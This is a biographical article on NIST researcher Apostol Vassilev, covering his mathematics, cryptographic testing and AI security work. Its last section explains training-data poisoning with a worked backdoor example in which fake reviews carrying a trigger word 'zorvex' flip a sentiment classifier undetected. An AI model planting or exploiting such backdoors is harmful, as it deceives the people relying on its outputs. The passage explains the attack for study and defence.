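# Apostol Vassilev: a NIST career from cryptographic testing to AI security

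## Education, industry work and posts at NIST

Apostol Vassilev is a mathematician who works on computer security and artificial intelligence at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, sorts the known attacks on AI systems and the defences against them into a common vocabulary. In 2026 he published a proof which, according to NIST, shows that no finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters meant to keep an AI system within its operator's policy) holds against every hostile prompt. Both works matter to anyone who deploys AI, because they cover which attacks to expect and how far defences can be relied on. He came to these questions fairly late, after a doctorate in numerical analysis, years in industry and a period checking encryption products for the government.

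NIST is a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department that does measurement research and writes technical standards and guidance. Vassilev works in its Computer Security Division, part of the Information Technology Laboratory. The laboratory had an annual budget of $120 million and more than 350 employees in 2013, according to ICMC (2013), the programme of the first International Cryptographic Module Conference. The division is best known for its rules on federal encryption. NIST issues Federal Information Processing Standards after the Secretary of Commerce approves them, as described in NIST's *Personal Identity Verification (PIV) of Federal Employees and Contractors*, and federal agencies must follow them. A company that wants to sell encryption to an agency must also meet the federal standard, but most NIST guidance is voluntary outside the federal government, and the AI taxonomy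 is voluntary for everyone.

Vassilev's work at NIST has involved cryptographic modules and adversarial machine learning. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software in a product that carries out encryption, signing and key handling. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them.

### Numerical analysis at Texas A&M

Vassilev received his doctorate in mathematics from Texas A&M University in 1996 under Richard Ewing, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Apostol Vassilev*. His dissertation was on numerical methods for multiphase flow in porous media, such as oil and water moving together through rock. Because a computer cannot handle the continuous equations of such a flow directly, mathematicians replace them with a very large system of algebraic equations on a grid (discretization) and solve that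 system by successive approximation (iteration). Vassilev worked on both discretization and iteration. He had published papers with Ewing and Raytcho Lazarov in 1992 and 1994 on adaptive methods and on grids with local refinement in time and space, which are listed on NIST's *Apostol Vassilev (Fed)* (2019).

The only source for Vassilev's years before Texas is *Apostol Vassilev*, his entry in The Org, an online staff directory. The entry lists a bachelor's degree in electronics from the Technical University of Sofia and research positions at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences and Brookhaven National Laboratory. The Brookhaven position is at least plausible, since Joseph Pasciak, one of his co-authors in the 1990s, worked there.

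With Pasciak and James Bramble he wrote the paper that best shows what he did as a mathematician. Bramble, Pasciak and Vassilev, in *Analysis of the Inexact Uzawa Algorithm for Saddle Point Problems*, published in 1997, studied systems of the form

AX + BᵀY = F
BX = G

where X and Y are the unknowns, F and G are given, and A is a symmetric positive definite matrix (one that behaves, roughly, like a positive number). In a slow viscous flow, X would be the fluid's velocity and Y its pressure. The second line is a constraint, for instance that fluid neither appears nor vanishes, and Y is the force that makes X obey it. The name comes from geometry: the solution sits at a point that is a minimum in the X direction and a maximum in the Y direction, like the middle of a saddle.

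The Uzawa algorithm, an older method, alternates two updates:

1. X(new) = X + A⁻¹(F − AX − BᵀY)
2. Y(new) = Y + τ(B·X(new) − G)

The first update solves the top equation for X with Y held fixed. The second changes Y in proportion to how far the new X is from satisfying the constraint, with τ as the step size. In the smallest possible case, the equations are 2x + y = 4 and x = 1, and the solution is x = 1, y = 2. With τ = 1 and a starting value of y = 0, the first update gives x = (4 − 0)/2 = 2. This is 1 too large, so y rises by 1 to 1. The next two rounds give x = 1.5, y = 1.5 and then x = 1.25, y = 1.75, with the error in y halving each round.

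Dividing by 2 is easy, but when A has a million rows, applying A⁻¹ is a large computation that itself needs an iteration, and the Uzawa algorithm requires it in every round. The inexact version replaces A⁻¹ with Q_A⁻¹, where Q_A is a stand-in for A that a computer can invert quickly. If the substitute in the toy problem divides by 4 instead of 2, then starting from x = 0 and y = 0, x goes 1, 1.5, 1.625, 1.53 and y goes 0, 0.5, 1.125, 1.66. y then overshoots, reaching about 2.22 in the seventh round, before both numbers settle on the right answer. Each round takes less computation, but the method needs more rounds.

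It is not obvious that the shortcut should always arrive, because an error in X now feeds into Y and comes back. Bramble and colleagues proved that it does, provided the substitutes have the right scale. Q_A has to be larger than A, in the sense that matrices can be larger, and a second substitute Q_B, which takes over the role of the step size, has to be at least as large as BA⁻¹Bᵀ. Their bound on the speed uses two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, γ, bounds the factor by which the exact method shrinks the error in Y each round. The second, δ, is the corresponding factor for the simple iteration that solves equations in A with the help of Q_A. In a suitable measure of error, the inexact method shrinks the total error each round by a factor of at most

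ρ = ½[γ(1 − δ) + √(γ²(1 − δ)² + 4δ)]

which is never more than 1 − ½(1 − γ)(1 − δ), and so always below 1. When the substitute is perfect, δ is 0 and ρ falls back to γ, the exact method's own rate. In the toy problem γ and δ are both ½ and ρ comes to about 0.84. The true long-run factor there is about 0.71, so the bound is safe and somewhat pessimistic.

The easily computed substitute is often a few iterations of another solver, whose output depends nonlinearly on its input. The convergence proof then requires δ, now the relative error of this inner solver, to be less than (1 − γ)/(3 − γ). This threshold is 0.2 for γ = ½ and falls towards zero as γ approaches 1. Bacuta later removed this weakness in *Saddle Point System Discretization Without the Discrete LBB Condition*, proving convergence for any symmetric saddle-point problem provided the relative error stays below a fixed bound smaller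 than one third, whatever the value of γ.

The paper did not introduce the method. Elman and Golub (1994), in *Inexact and Preconditioned Uzawa Algorithms for Saddle Point Problems*, had already shown that an approximate inner solve will do under fairly modest requirements, and engineers used the shortcut widely because it was simple and took little memory. What Bramble and colleagues added was a guarantee under weaker conditions than earlier proofs had needed. Convergence can still be painfully slow, and their own experiments make this plain. On a test problem in viscous flow they deliberately tried the crudest Q_A available, a multiple of the identity matrix. After 200 rounds on the finest grid the relative error stood at 2.7, worse than at the start, while a rival conjugate gradient method had brought it down to 0.02. (They measured this error differently from the error in the theorem,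 so the rise does not contradict the proof.)

### Rock layers, smart cards and a testing laboratory

Neither this work nor his first industrial work concerned security. He defended his dissertation in spring 1996, according to Texas A&M University, and a first patent application on software for modelling underground rock had been filed by the end of October. The Canadian version, Graf and Vassilev (1999), belonged to a branch of the oil services company Schlumberger.

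In geology, a horizon is the surface between two layers of rock, and a fault is a break along which the layers have slipped. *Automatic non-artificially extended fault surface based horizon modeling system* (Graf and Vassilev, 2000) uses seismic and well data to build a three-dimensional model of all the horizons and faults in a formation. According to the claims in RPX's copy of the follow-up patent, the program first fits each horizon as if there were no faults, then computes where that surface meets each fault, and filters around the places where the intersections are inconsistent.

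Vassilev was the sole inventor of a later system for handling reverse faults. These faults push one block of rock up over its neighbour, so a vertical well can pass through the same horizon twice, and the horizon no longer has a single depth at each point on the map. According to the abstract of the European Patent Office's *Automated system for modeling faulted multi-valued horizons* (2008), his method divides the reservoir into blocks along the fault so that every horizon has one depth within each block. Extra constraints then make the pieces on either side meet wherever the real fault has ended, according to Justia's text of the same title.

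By 2005 Vassilev was working on smart cards, plastic cards with a chip that can store secret keys and compute with them. *Method for secure delegation of trust from a security device* (Vassilev and Sachdeva, 2009), a patent filed in 2005 and owned by the card maker Gemalto, addresses a problem with newer cards that could connect to a website by themselves and log in with credentials stored on the chip. When a website accepts a login, it sends a "security context", data that serves as a pass for the rest of the visit, to whatever logged in. With these cards, the pass went to the card instead of the browser the user was working in.

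The patent describes a handover through a small add-on in the browser:

1. The card shows the add-on a certificate from its manufacturer, and the add-on checks it.
2. The user types a password or PIN, which the add-on forwards and the card compares with its own record.
3. The user picks a website, and the card logs in there and receives the pass.
4. The card gives the pass to the add-on, which stores it on the computer, and the browser presents it to the website.

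The add-on verifies that the card is genuine before sending the password, and the website login credentials can stay on the chip. The design protects the session less than the stored credentials, because malicious software on the computer could presumably copy the pass once it arrives and take over the session. The same software could also capture the PIN as the user types it.

In *Personal Brokerage of Web Service Access* (2007), Vassilev, Du Castel and Ali proposed using the same cards more broadly, with one card acting as a personal broker between unrelated web services so that its owner could sign on to all of them simply. The article's catalogue record lists Texas A&M as the author's institution, which is hard to reconcile with the Gemalto patent of the same period and may be an indexing error. The Org lists Vassilev as a senior engineer at Schlumberger and then principal architect at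 Gemalto, but no other source gives those job titles.

His later biographies credit him with five US patents, but Patent Leaderboard's *Apostol Vassilev* lists six. The last, from 2015, is on providing security services with a secure device.

His next employer, atsec, is a private company that tests security products against official standards. NIST made it an interim test facility for federal identity cards in 2005, according to Help Net Security's *atsec information security corporation Designated Interim Personal Identity Verification Program Test Facility* (2005). Under this arrangement, a private laboratory does the testing and charges the manufacturer, and the government programme checks the result and issues the certificate. By November 2009 Vassilev was managing atsec's laboratory. SecureIDNews' *atsec conducts testing with charismathics’ CSSI Middleware* (2009) quotes him on the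 first test of identity-card software under a revised NIST specification. He said that going first brought "a lot of challenges and hidden costs", because both the scope of the testing and the tools had changed. The directory entry also lists him as atsec's director of federal information security programs.

Vassilev also founded a company, NetIDSys. Texas A&M University lists him among its former doctoral students as the company's founder and chief executive, while The Org lists him as founder and lead engineer. Neither source gives dates or describes what the firm made.

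### Posts at NIST

The Org is the only source that dates his move to NIST to March 2013, but the other evidence is consistent with that date. In September 2013 ICMC introduced him as a "cybersecurity expert" in the Computer Security Division and a staff member of the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which checks that cryptographic modules meet the federal standard. Having left a laboratory that submitted work to the program, he now reviewed modules for it and helped write the guidance on applying the standard. The Org also lists him as chairman of a CMVP working group of government and industry members that was trying to make the testing more efficient.

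After that, sources give him various titles. Around 2023, the author's note on Vassilev in *Powerful AI Is Already Here*, a NIST blog post, called him a research team supervisor. His NIST staff page, last updated in September 2024, has "Research Supervisor". The Org's undated entry gives both "Research Team Supervisor" and "Research Team Lead", and the IoT Security Foundation's *Apostol Vassilev*, also undated, has "research manager". A NIST news release from June 2026 called him "a senior scientist". NIST's staff list for the division gives him no title and places him in a group led by Jay Rekhi. These titles don't establish a series of promotions, because they overlap, half the pages are undated, and "senior scientist" may be only a press officer's description.

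Researchr's *Apostol Vassilev* has the longest list of the team's subjects: adversarial machine learning, bias in AI, large language models, automated security testing, and threshold cryptography, which splits a secret key among several parties. The IoT Security Foundation's biography has a shorter list, focused on adversarial machine learning and robust AI for self-driving vehicles.

In the blog post, Vassilev described a planned study of bias in consumer credit, where AI helps decide who gets a loan and at what rate. Models learn from past lending decisions and can repeat the prejudice in them. He was also interested in what happens when a loan officer works with such a model, since nobody knew whether the two sets of biases would compound or cancel out. NIST held a workshop in August 2022 to frame the research questions, published a project description, and then sought banks and technology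 companies to take part. NIST could not compel any of them to join, and Vassilev's pitch was that "doing the right thing also makes good business sense."

Vassilev also has roles at OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance. He sits on the expert review board of its generative AI project and is a founding member of its effort to score the severity of AI vulnerabilities, according to ICMC's *Apostol Vassilev*, an undated speaker biography. The Commerce Department has awarded him a bronze medal, according to the IoT Security Foundation.

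## Cryptographic testing, random numbers and split keys

The encryption algorithms that NIST approves are public and heavily studied. When a product that uses them fails, the cause is usually a mistake in the code, a device picking a key that others can guess, or a thief copying the key from the only machine that holds it, rather than a flaw in the algorithm. Vassilev worked on all three problems before he turned to AI.

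### Automating the checks on encryption products

NIST and the Canadian government have run the CMVP together since 1995. As with federal identity cards, the vendor hires an accredited private laboratory to do the testing. It checks the module against the standard FIPS 140-3, and staff at NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review its report. The module's algorithms must first pass a separate test. According to NIST, the laboratories were also still running all of the algorithm tests in 2009.

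Vassilev, Celi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Automation of the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* why validation took so long. Laboratories tested by hand and wrote up the results as "English language essays", which reviewers had to read one by one. Modules became more numerous and complex, but the staff did not grow to match, and reports often arrived incomplete. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing and validation could take up to two years, while software makers now release new versions every few weeks or months.

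The delay can make users less safe. A certificate covers a particular version of a module in a particular environment, so a vendor who patches a security hole may no longer have a validated product. A federal agency then has to choose between software with a known hole and encryption without a valid certificate. NIST has issued interim certificates after a less rigorous review, but these last two years instead of the usual five, according to atsec, the testing company where Vassilev once worked.

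Algorithms were the easiest part to automate, because an encryption algorithm has one correct output for each input. Vassilev co-edited the specification for the automated test with Barry Fussell of Cisco. In the version that Fussell, Vassilev and Booth (2019), in *Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol*, published as an internet draft, the exchange runs as follows:

1. Client software connected to the device under test tells NIST's server which algorithms and settings the module supports.
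2. The server generates a set of test inputs for each algorithm. For a cipher, these could be keys and messages to encrypt.
3. The client runs the inputs through the module and returns the module's answers.
4. The server checks the answers and reports which ones are correct.

Once every set has passed, the client can request a validation, which ties the results to a named product and to the processor and operating system it ran on.

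The server checks only the module's answers, so the test doesn't show how the module stores its keys, and it can miss a bug that appears only on rare inputs. The exchange also doesn't prove that the module computed the answers itself, since a dishonest vendor could generate them with a reliable library on another machine. This may be one reason NIST requires accreditation even from vendors who test their own products.

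Validation became much faster. Most algorithm validations took a few minutes from end to end, according to Celi (2021), in *Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP)*. According to NIST's *2024 Bronze Medal Award* (2024), there had been 2.3 million tests since 2019, 80% of which could not have been done before. Developers can now run tests early in a product's development, so many of these tests may be repeated runs on unfinished products.

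Vassilev shared the Commerce Department bronze medal for the test server with Robert Staples, Benjamin Livelsberger, Christopher Celi and Harold Booth. The medal is the highest honorary award that NIST's director can grant, according to NIST (2011).

Testing whole modules is harder to automate, because the standard also covers documentation and physical security, which produce no output to compare. Vassilev was the first author of the 2021 plan to automate module testing, and Celi and colleagues credit him with leading the project at the start and dividing it into three parts. One part sorted the standard's requirements by the kind of evidence each needs, another built the submission protocol, and the third moved the program's computing to the cloud. He is not an author of the 2026 guide.

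Under the new design, a laboratory first registers what the module can do, and the server returns only the requirements that apply to that module. The laboratory then submits its evidence in a fixed, machine-readable format, all at once or piece by piece, and learns immediately if something is missing. People still do the final review. Celi and colleagues cite a network switch submitted as a software module as a mistake that a human reviewer should catch.

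NIST published the guide as a draft in April 2026 and was then integrating the tools into the working program. The project was to begin with software modules at the lowest of four security levels, but it went further because the team found that hardware and the higher levels took little extra work. Under the 2021 plan, the project was also to address the problem of patches, but the tools described in 2026 handle only a module's first full submission. Celi and colleagues leave it to future phases to handle submissions that only fix a vulnerability, so an agency with a patched module still faces the same choice as before.

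Limited staffing at NIST adds to the need for automation. atsec's *Now is the Time* argued that personnel cuts there had made it urgent to modernize the process. atsec has an interest in the change, since it took part in the project and makes money from validations, but the guide also attributes the delays to limited staff.

### Randomness from a remote server

A server can test a cipher by comparing its output with the correct output, but a random number generator has no correct output to compare against. Statistical tests can show that its output looks random, but not that it is unpredictable. In *Entropy as a Service*, their slides for a conference talk in May, Vassilev and Staples (2016) gave the example of the binary digits of π, which pass such tests although anyone can compute them. They saw the difficulty of testing for unpredictability as an obstacle to automating the CMVP, and proposed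 that devices obtain their randomness from a source already known to be good.

In cryptography, entropy measures the unpredictability of the data a device uses to make its secret keys. A desktop computer collects entropy from keystrokes, mouse movements and disk timing. A router has no keyboard or mouse and often makes its keys when first switched on, when it has collected almost no entropy. Two routers of the same model may then start from the same internal state and produce the same key.

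A partial match is also dangerous. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and the key is safe as long as nobody can factor that product. Suppose two routers start in the same state and pick the same first prime, but a small difference in timing gives them different second primes. With tiny numbers, one router might publish 11 × 13 = 143 and the other 11 × 17 = 187. Factoring a real product is extremely hard, but finding the largest number that divides both products is easy, even when they have hundreds of digits. In this example that number is 11, and dividing each product by it reveals the other prime, which breaks both keys.

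Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, found this happening across the internet. They collected public keys from servers using TLS, which secures websites, and SSH, used for remote logins. They found that 0.75% of the TLS certificates shared keys because of insufficient entropy, and suspected that another 1.70% came from the same faulty software. They also obtained the RSA private keys of 0.50% of the TLS servers and 0.03% of the SSH servers, because the servers' public keys had factors in common. Nearly all the vulnerable machines were devices such as routers, firewalls and server management cards, and the team notified 54 manufacturers, according to the study's website, *Widespread Weak Keys in Network Devices*.

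The remedy that Vassilev and Staples (2016), in *Entropy as a Service*, proposed in the magazine *Computer* was a network of servers that send random data to devices on request. The device needs a piece of trusted hardware, such as a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that holds a private key and does not release it. NIST's *Entropy as a Service EaaS* gives the steps:

1. An application on the device gets the public key from the trusted hardware and the current time from a time server.
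2. It sends the public key to the entropy server over an ordinary, unencrypted connection.
3. The server takes the next value from its random source, signs it, adds the time, and sends it back encrypted with the device's public key.
4. The application passes the reply to the trusted hardware, which checks the signature and the time and decrypts the value with its private key.

The encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the value, and the signature shows that it came from the real server. The timestamp prevents a replay, in which an attacker records an old reply and resends it so that the device reuses old randomness.

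The server could still keep a copy of what it sent. NIST therefore warns against making a key directly from the reply. It recommends that devices combine data from at least two independent servers in different parts of the world with their own randomness, then make their keys locally from the mixture. If the device mixes the values by padding a short one with zeros and adding it bit by bit to a longer one, the end of the result is the same as the end of the longer value, so a server that kept a copy of that value would have part of the result. Vassilev and Staples preferred to put all the values through a hash function, which scrambles them together so that nobody can work out the result without knowing every input.

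When the proposal came up on a cryptography mailing list in August 2019, the engineer Bill Cox called it "just a bad paper". Cox (2019), in *Entropy as a Service*, pointed out that the device needs randomness because it cannot make a good secret key, but it must already have a private key that attackers don't know to receive the randomness safely. Other ways of setting up a secure connection have the same problem. In *Initial entropy with no HWRNG* (2020), a discussion among developers of the NetBSD operating system, a participant called Mouse considered Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two strangers agree on a secret while others listen but also requires both sides to start with something unpredictable.

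The trusted hardware may not resolve Cox's objection, depending on where its key came from. If the chip made the key with its own random number generator, the key is only as good as that generator. A bad generator produces a key that an eavesdropper can guess and use to decrypt the reply, while a device with a good generator has little need of a remote one. Even special security hardware can have a bad generator. Vassilev and Staples's own slides include certified smart cards whose hardware generator got stuck repeating a short pattern, and whose RSA keys researchers then factored.

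If the manufacturer made the key on good equipment and loaded it into the chip, the device starts with a secret it did not have to make, which breaks the circle. But the manufacturer could instead have loaded a few hundred random bits, from which a good generator can produce a practically unlimited number of keys. Hallam-Baker (2019), replying to Cox in *Entropy as a Service*, thought the factory was almost the only place where such a service would be useful, and even there he would not fully have trusted a manufacturer's word that it had done the job properly. Keys loaded at the factory are also not always unique. According to a draft from the IRTF, an internet research body, smartphones often carry a key pair shared by a large batch of phones. This protects the owners' privacy, but any phone in the batch could decrypt a reply encrypted with that key.

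Cox was right that the protocol cannot create a first secret, but his objection doesn't apply to the whole proposal. An eavesdropper who has guessed the device's first key also needs to have recorded the reply. The 2012 attack required no eavesdropping, since anyone could collect the public keys and compare them years later. Fresh data from a remote server would have made those keys different from one another, even if the first exchange was badly protected.

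A remote source is also useful for machines that start with a good secret and then lose it. Jagannathan, a security architect at the software company VMware, mentioned cloud virtual machines in the presentation *Entropy as a Service*. Copying a virtual machine also copies the state of its random number generator, so the copies need new randomness before making any keys. Jagannathan proposed replacing NIST's plain connection and timestamps with standard TLS, and listed ways to protect the first connection, including a preloaded key, preloaded random bits and a longer startup during which the device collects its own entropy.

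The problem that Heninger and colleagues found has become much smaller. In samples of 10 million RSA keys, the number that shared a prime fell from over 20,000 in 2015 to just over 1,200 in 2021, according to *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices*, by the security ratings company Bitsight. Bitsight thinks that many vendors have fixed their generators and that most of the remaining weak keys are on old devices. This weakens the case for using a remote service to fix routers that generate weak keys, although the count misses keys that are guessable for other reasons.

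NIST says that the technology transfer is complete and that industry is using the design. *Post-Quantum Entropy as a Service for Embedded Systems*, which cites Vassilev's paper as a starting point, mentions a platform on Alibaba Cloud that supplies random numbers from quantum devices to the payment service Alipay.

### Splitting a key

In a blockchain pilot described in *Quantum-resistance in blockchain networks*, the entropy provider worked around the first-key problem by splitting the first key into several parts and sending each through a different encrypted channel. The receiving computer combined the parts, used the key for one connection and discarded it. An eavesdropper would have had to break into every channel to get the key, but losing any one part would have made the key useless.

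Threshold schemes remove that weakness by requiring only some of the parts. In a two-of-three scheme, three machines each hold a share of a key, and any two of them can use it together. A thief who breaks into one machine learns nothing about the key, and if one machine fails, the other two can still use the key.

The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a line. Take 7 as the secret and do all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Choose a random slope, say 3, to get the line 7 + 3x. The shares are its values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

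- at x = 1, 7 + 3 = 10
- at x = 2, 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2
- at x = 3, 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5

The holders of the shares 10 and 2 can subtract to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then go back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 and get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Someone who holds only the 10 learns nothing about the secret, because each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one line that passes through 10 at x = 1.

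If the machines had to rebuild the key each time they used it, the machine that rebuilt it would again be a single point of failure. A threshold scheme lets them compute with the shares instead. Suppose the task is to multiply the secret by 4. Each machine multiplies its own share, which gives 7, 8 and 9 modulo 11. These lie on a new line with slope 1, whose value at x = 0 is 6. That is the right answer, since 4 × 7 = 28 leaves 6, and no machine ever had the 7. (Anyone who saw the 6 could divide by 4 and recover the secret, so real signature schemes use operations that are hard to reverse.)

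How much splitting the key helps depends on how independent the machines are. If an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each one separately, the chance of getting at least two of the three is 2.8%. If all three run the same software with the same vulnerability, the chance is close to 10%. If each machine is more likely than not to be broken into, splitting the key among three makes theft more likely.

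Luís Brandão, Nicky Mouha and Vassilev examined such trade-offs in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (2019), a NIST report on whether and how to standardize these schemes. The report also covered validation, since the CMVP usually validates a single module that holds a key, a model that does not fit threshold schemes. In 2020, Brandão, Michael Davidson and Vassilev followed it with a roadmap that separated schemes that run on several machines from those that run inside a single device.

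Splitting a key inside one device is mainly meant to stop leaks. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it handles, and an attacker who measures it can sometimes work out the key. This is harder when no part of the circuit handles the whole key. Vassilev also co-wrote *RTL-PSC* (2019) with Miao He, Jungmin Park and colleagues. It presents a way to estimate, before a chip is made, how much its power consumption would reveal, using only the chip's design code.

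The roadmap led to a public call for candidate schemes that run on several machines. Brandão and René Peralta drafted the call for NIST in January 2023 and revised it in March 2025. They asked cryptographers to submit specifications and working code for others to examine.

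## From text classifiers to a taxonomy of attacks on AI

Vassilev's first machine learning paper, *BowTie* (Vassilev, 2019), was a response to the backlog in the CMVP, where reviewers had to read a long essay about every encryption product. He wanted to know whether a neural network could do some of the reading. As a first test, he trained one to sort film reviews into positive and negative, because researchers already had tens of thousands of labelled reviews.

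He moved from cryptography to AI gradually. In NIST's list of his publications, BowTie appears in April 2019, the same month as a bulletin on threshold schemes. Papers on leaks from chips and on split keys continue until July 2020, and the plan for automating the CMVP followed in 2021. Everything on the list from 2022 onwards concerns AI or self-driving vehicles.

### Film reviews and abusive posts

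BowTie processes a review in four steps:

1. It gives each of the roughly 89,500 words in the collection a position in a long list.
2. At each word's position it enters the number of times the word occurs in the review, multiplied by the word's polarity, a score for how positive or negative the word tends to be. Absent words get a zero.
3. It passes the list through several layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives. Training sets the weights.
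4. It turns the final sum x into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and calls the review positive if the result is at least 0.5.

Suppose "boring" has a polarity of −2 and "great" has +3, and a review uses "boring" twice and "great" once. With all weights equal to 1, the sum is −4 + 3 = −1 and the probability is 0.27, so the review counts as negative. The method ignores word order, so "boring" still adds −2 when a reviewer calls a film "not boring".

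With the settings Vassilev recommended, the network computes only weighted sums between layers. A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so the finished network can compute only what a single layer could, which makes it a form of logistic regression, a statistical method much older than deep learning. He used several layers to keep numerical errors down during training. He took the idea from multigrid methods in numerical analysis, citing a book by James Bramble, his co-author on the Uzawa algorithm.

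On a Stanford collection of 50,000 reviews, half for training and half for testing, BowTie got about 88% right when it recorded only which words were present, and about 89% with polarity. On a laptop, each pass through the training data took 3 seconds, compared with 91 seconds for a more elaborate network with similar accuracy.

Vassilev also reported nearly 92% on a second collection, distributed with the Keras software, and took this as evidence that the network transfers well to new text. The figure is probably too high. Both collections contain 50,000 film reviews, and only about 35 words in the Keras collection were missing from the Stanford word list, nearly all of them numbers and dates. They are almost certainly the same reviews, in which case the network had already trained on half of them.

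He concluded that computers might be the only practical way to assess cryptographic test reports quickly and objectively. A film classifier is weak evidence for that because, as he pointed out, a test report argues that a product meets a requirement, and the reviewer has to tell a sound argument from a faulty one. The network would also have needed new word scores and a large set of labelled reports. The CMVP project eventually replaced the essays with machine-readable evidence, which left much less text for a network to process.

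Vassilev's next classifier combined several models. Vassilev, Hasan and Jin (2020), in *Can you tell?*, called it SSNet after the sagittal stratum, a bundle of nerve fibres that helps people recognize sarcasm by putting together words, tone of voice and facial expressions. SSNet used BowTie, a network that reads the words in order, the language model BERT, and a model that encodes whole sentences. Each produces a probability p that the review is positive, and a small network combines the four:

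P = σ(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ − b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, b is an offset, and the weights w come from training on reviews held back from the four models. The weights averaged 0.45 for BowTie, 0.59 for the word-order network, 1.24 for BERT and 0.35 for the sentence encoder. In this example, b is half the sum of the weights, so four outputs of 0.5 give a combined probability of 0.5. If BERT gives a review 0.4 and the others give it 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the combined probability is 0.58, which is on the same side of 0.5 as the three weaker models. If BERT gives it 0.1 instead, the combined probability is 0.48, which is on BERT's side.

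SSNet classified 93.87% of the 25,000 test reviews correctly and BERT alone 93.10%, a difference of about 190 reviews. Most of that gain didn't depend on the trained weights, because following whichever model was most confident gave 93.60%. XLNet, a single larger model, already had a reported accuracy of more than 96% on the same reviews in 2019, although Vassilev and colleagues called their own result state of the art. The comparison with the brain is loose, because a listener gets separate information from a speaker's voice and face, whereas SSNet's four models all read the same text.

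The team then tried combining models on a harder problem. Vassilev, Jin and Hasan (2023), in *Meta learning with language models*, looked for "out of policy speech", posts that break a platform's rules, such as abuse aimed at a person or a group. In their main dataset about 80% of the posts were neutral. A program that called every post neutral would therefore be right 80% of the time and be useless, so the team relied on another measure. For each class of post they calculated

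F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of posts correctly assigned to the class, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. The average over all classes, macro-F1, gives a rare kind of abuse as much weight as neutral posts. The program that calls everything neutral would score only about 0.18.

They combined five openly available language models and then adjusted the probability cut-off for each class. A classifier trained mostly on neutral posts seldom gives a rare class a probability above 0.5, so the team replaced 0.5 with the cut-off that gave each class its best F1 on held-back posts. This gave a macro-F1 of 0.467, against 0.455 for an earlier BERT classifier. The cut-offs mattered more than the combination, which by itself scored 0.439, slightly below the best of the five models.

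On a second set of posts, written to expose the weaknesses of such classifiers, the system scored 0.690 and Perspective, Google's commercial tool, scored 0.702. The team had come close to its goal of matching a proprietary model with open ones, although one of the five models scored 0.692 on its own. None of these tools was good enough to remove posts without human supervision. The combined system wrongly flagged 46% of the harmless posts in this set, and Perspective flagged 52%.

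### Bias and the credit study

In BowTie, Vassilev had argued for automating reviews, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on the faults of quick human judgment. By 2023 he was also warning about the faults of machines. He wrote on NIST's blog that they tend to be more consistent than people, "but that does not make them fair."

He had by then co-written NIST's Special Publication 1270, a voluntary guide to bias in AI. In it, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three kinds of bias, all of which can affect a single loan decision:

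- Systemic bias comes from the way institutions work and needs no conscious prejudice. A bank that has long had few branches in poor districts will have few borrowers from them.
- Statistical and computational bias arises when the data do not represent the population. The bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so a model trained on its records learns nothing about the applicants it turned down.
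- Human bias is systematic error in people's thinking. A loan officer may trust the model's score too readily, or notice only the facts that support a first impression.

More representative data would help with the second problem but might not help with the others, which is why Schwartz and colleagues objected to purely technical remedies. They also noted that no single test of fairness covers every legal duty. In US hiring, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of discrimination. An employer that hires 60% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants would fall below that threshold, since 42 is 70% of 60. But an employer could pass every such comparison and still break disability law if its hiring test screens out one capable applicant because of a disability.

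The guide is better at describing bias than at measuring it. It calls its advice preliminary and leaves techniques for measuring systemic and human factors to later work.

Vassilev concluded on the blog that NIST should study bias one setting at a time. He wrote that ideas of fair lending have changed since the first interest-bearing loans in Mesopotamia, and that even today a mortgage calls for stricter checks than a car loan. A decision can also seem unfair when the data show no bias. This approach takes a lot of work because each setting needs its own definitions, data and tests.

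In August 2022, Vassilev, Booth and Souppaya published *Mitigating AI/ML Bias in Context*, a draft plan for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems with companies. The plan was to start with consumer credit. It had four scenarios, according to Vassilev (2022), in *Workshop Overview & Background*. One was about correcting bias in the data, another in the model during training, and a third in the output when nobody can see inside the model. The fourth was about loan officers working with AI.

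In November 2022, NIST's *Mitigating AI/ML Bias in Context* promised a free practice guide and, "in the coming months", a formal call for partners. Neither seems to have appeared. In late November 2026, the study was missing from NCCoE's *All Projects*, a list that includes archived projects. NIST does not appear to have announced a cancellation or given a reason, so it's unclear whether the study failed to attract banks, lost its funding or lapsed. The project did not answer Vassilev's question about whether the biases of people and machines compound or cancel out.

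### Poisoned training data

An attacker can deliberately mislead a model through its training data, as a lender's old records can do by accident. In October 2022 Vassilev published an article on such poisoning attacks with Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Anoop Singhal of NIST. According to the abstract in NIST's publication list, they argued that the security of machine learning needs more study before anyone relies on the technology in critical settings.

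A film classifier like BowTie is easy to attack with what security researchers call a backdoor. Suppose a studio slips a hundred fake reviews into the 25,000 used for training, each labelled positive and containing a made-up word, "zorvex". No genuine review uses the word, so the network learns to give it a strongly positive score, say +4. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changes, so the usual tests don't reveal the problem. But if the studio later adds "zorvex" to the review that scored −1 in the earlier example, the sum rises to 3 and the probability from 0.27 to 0.95.

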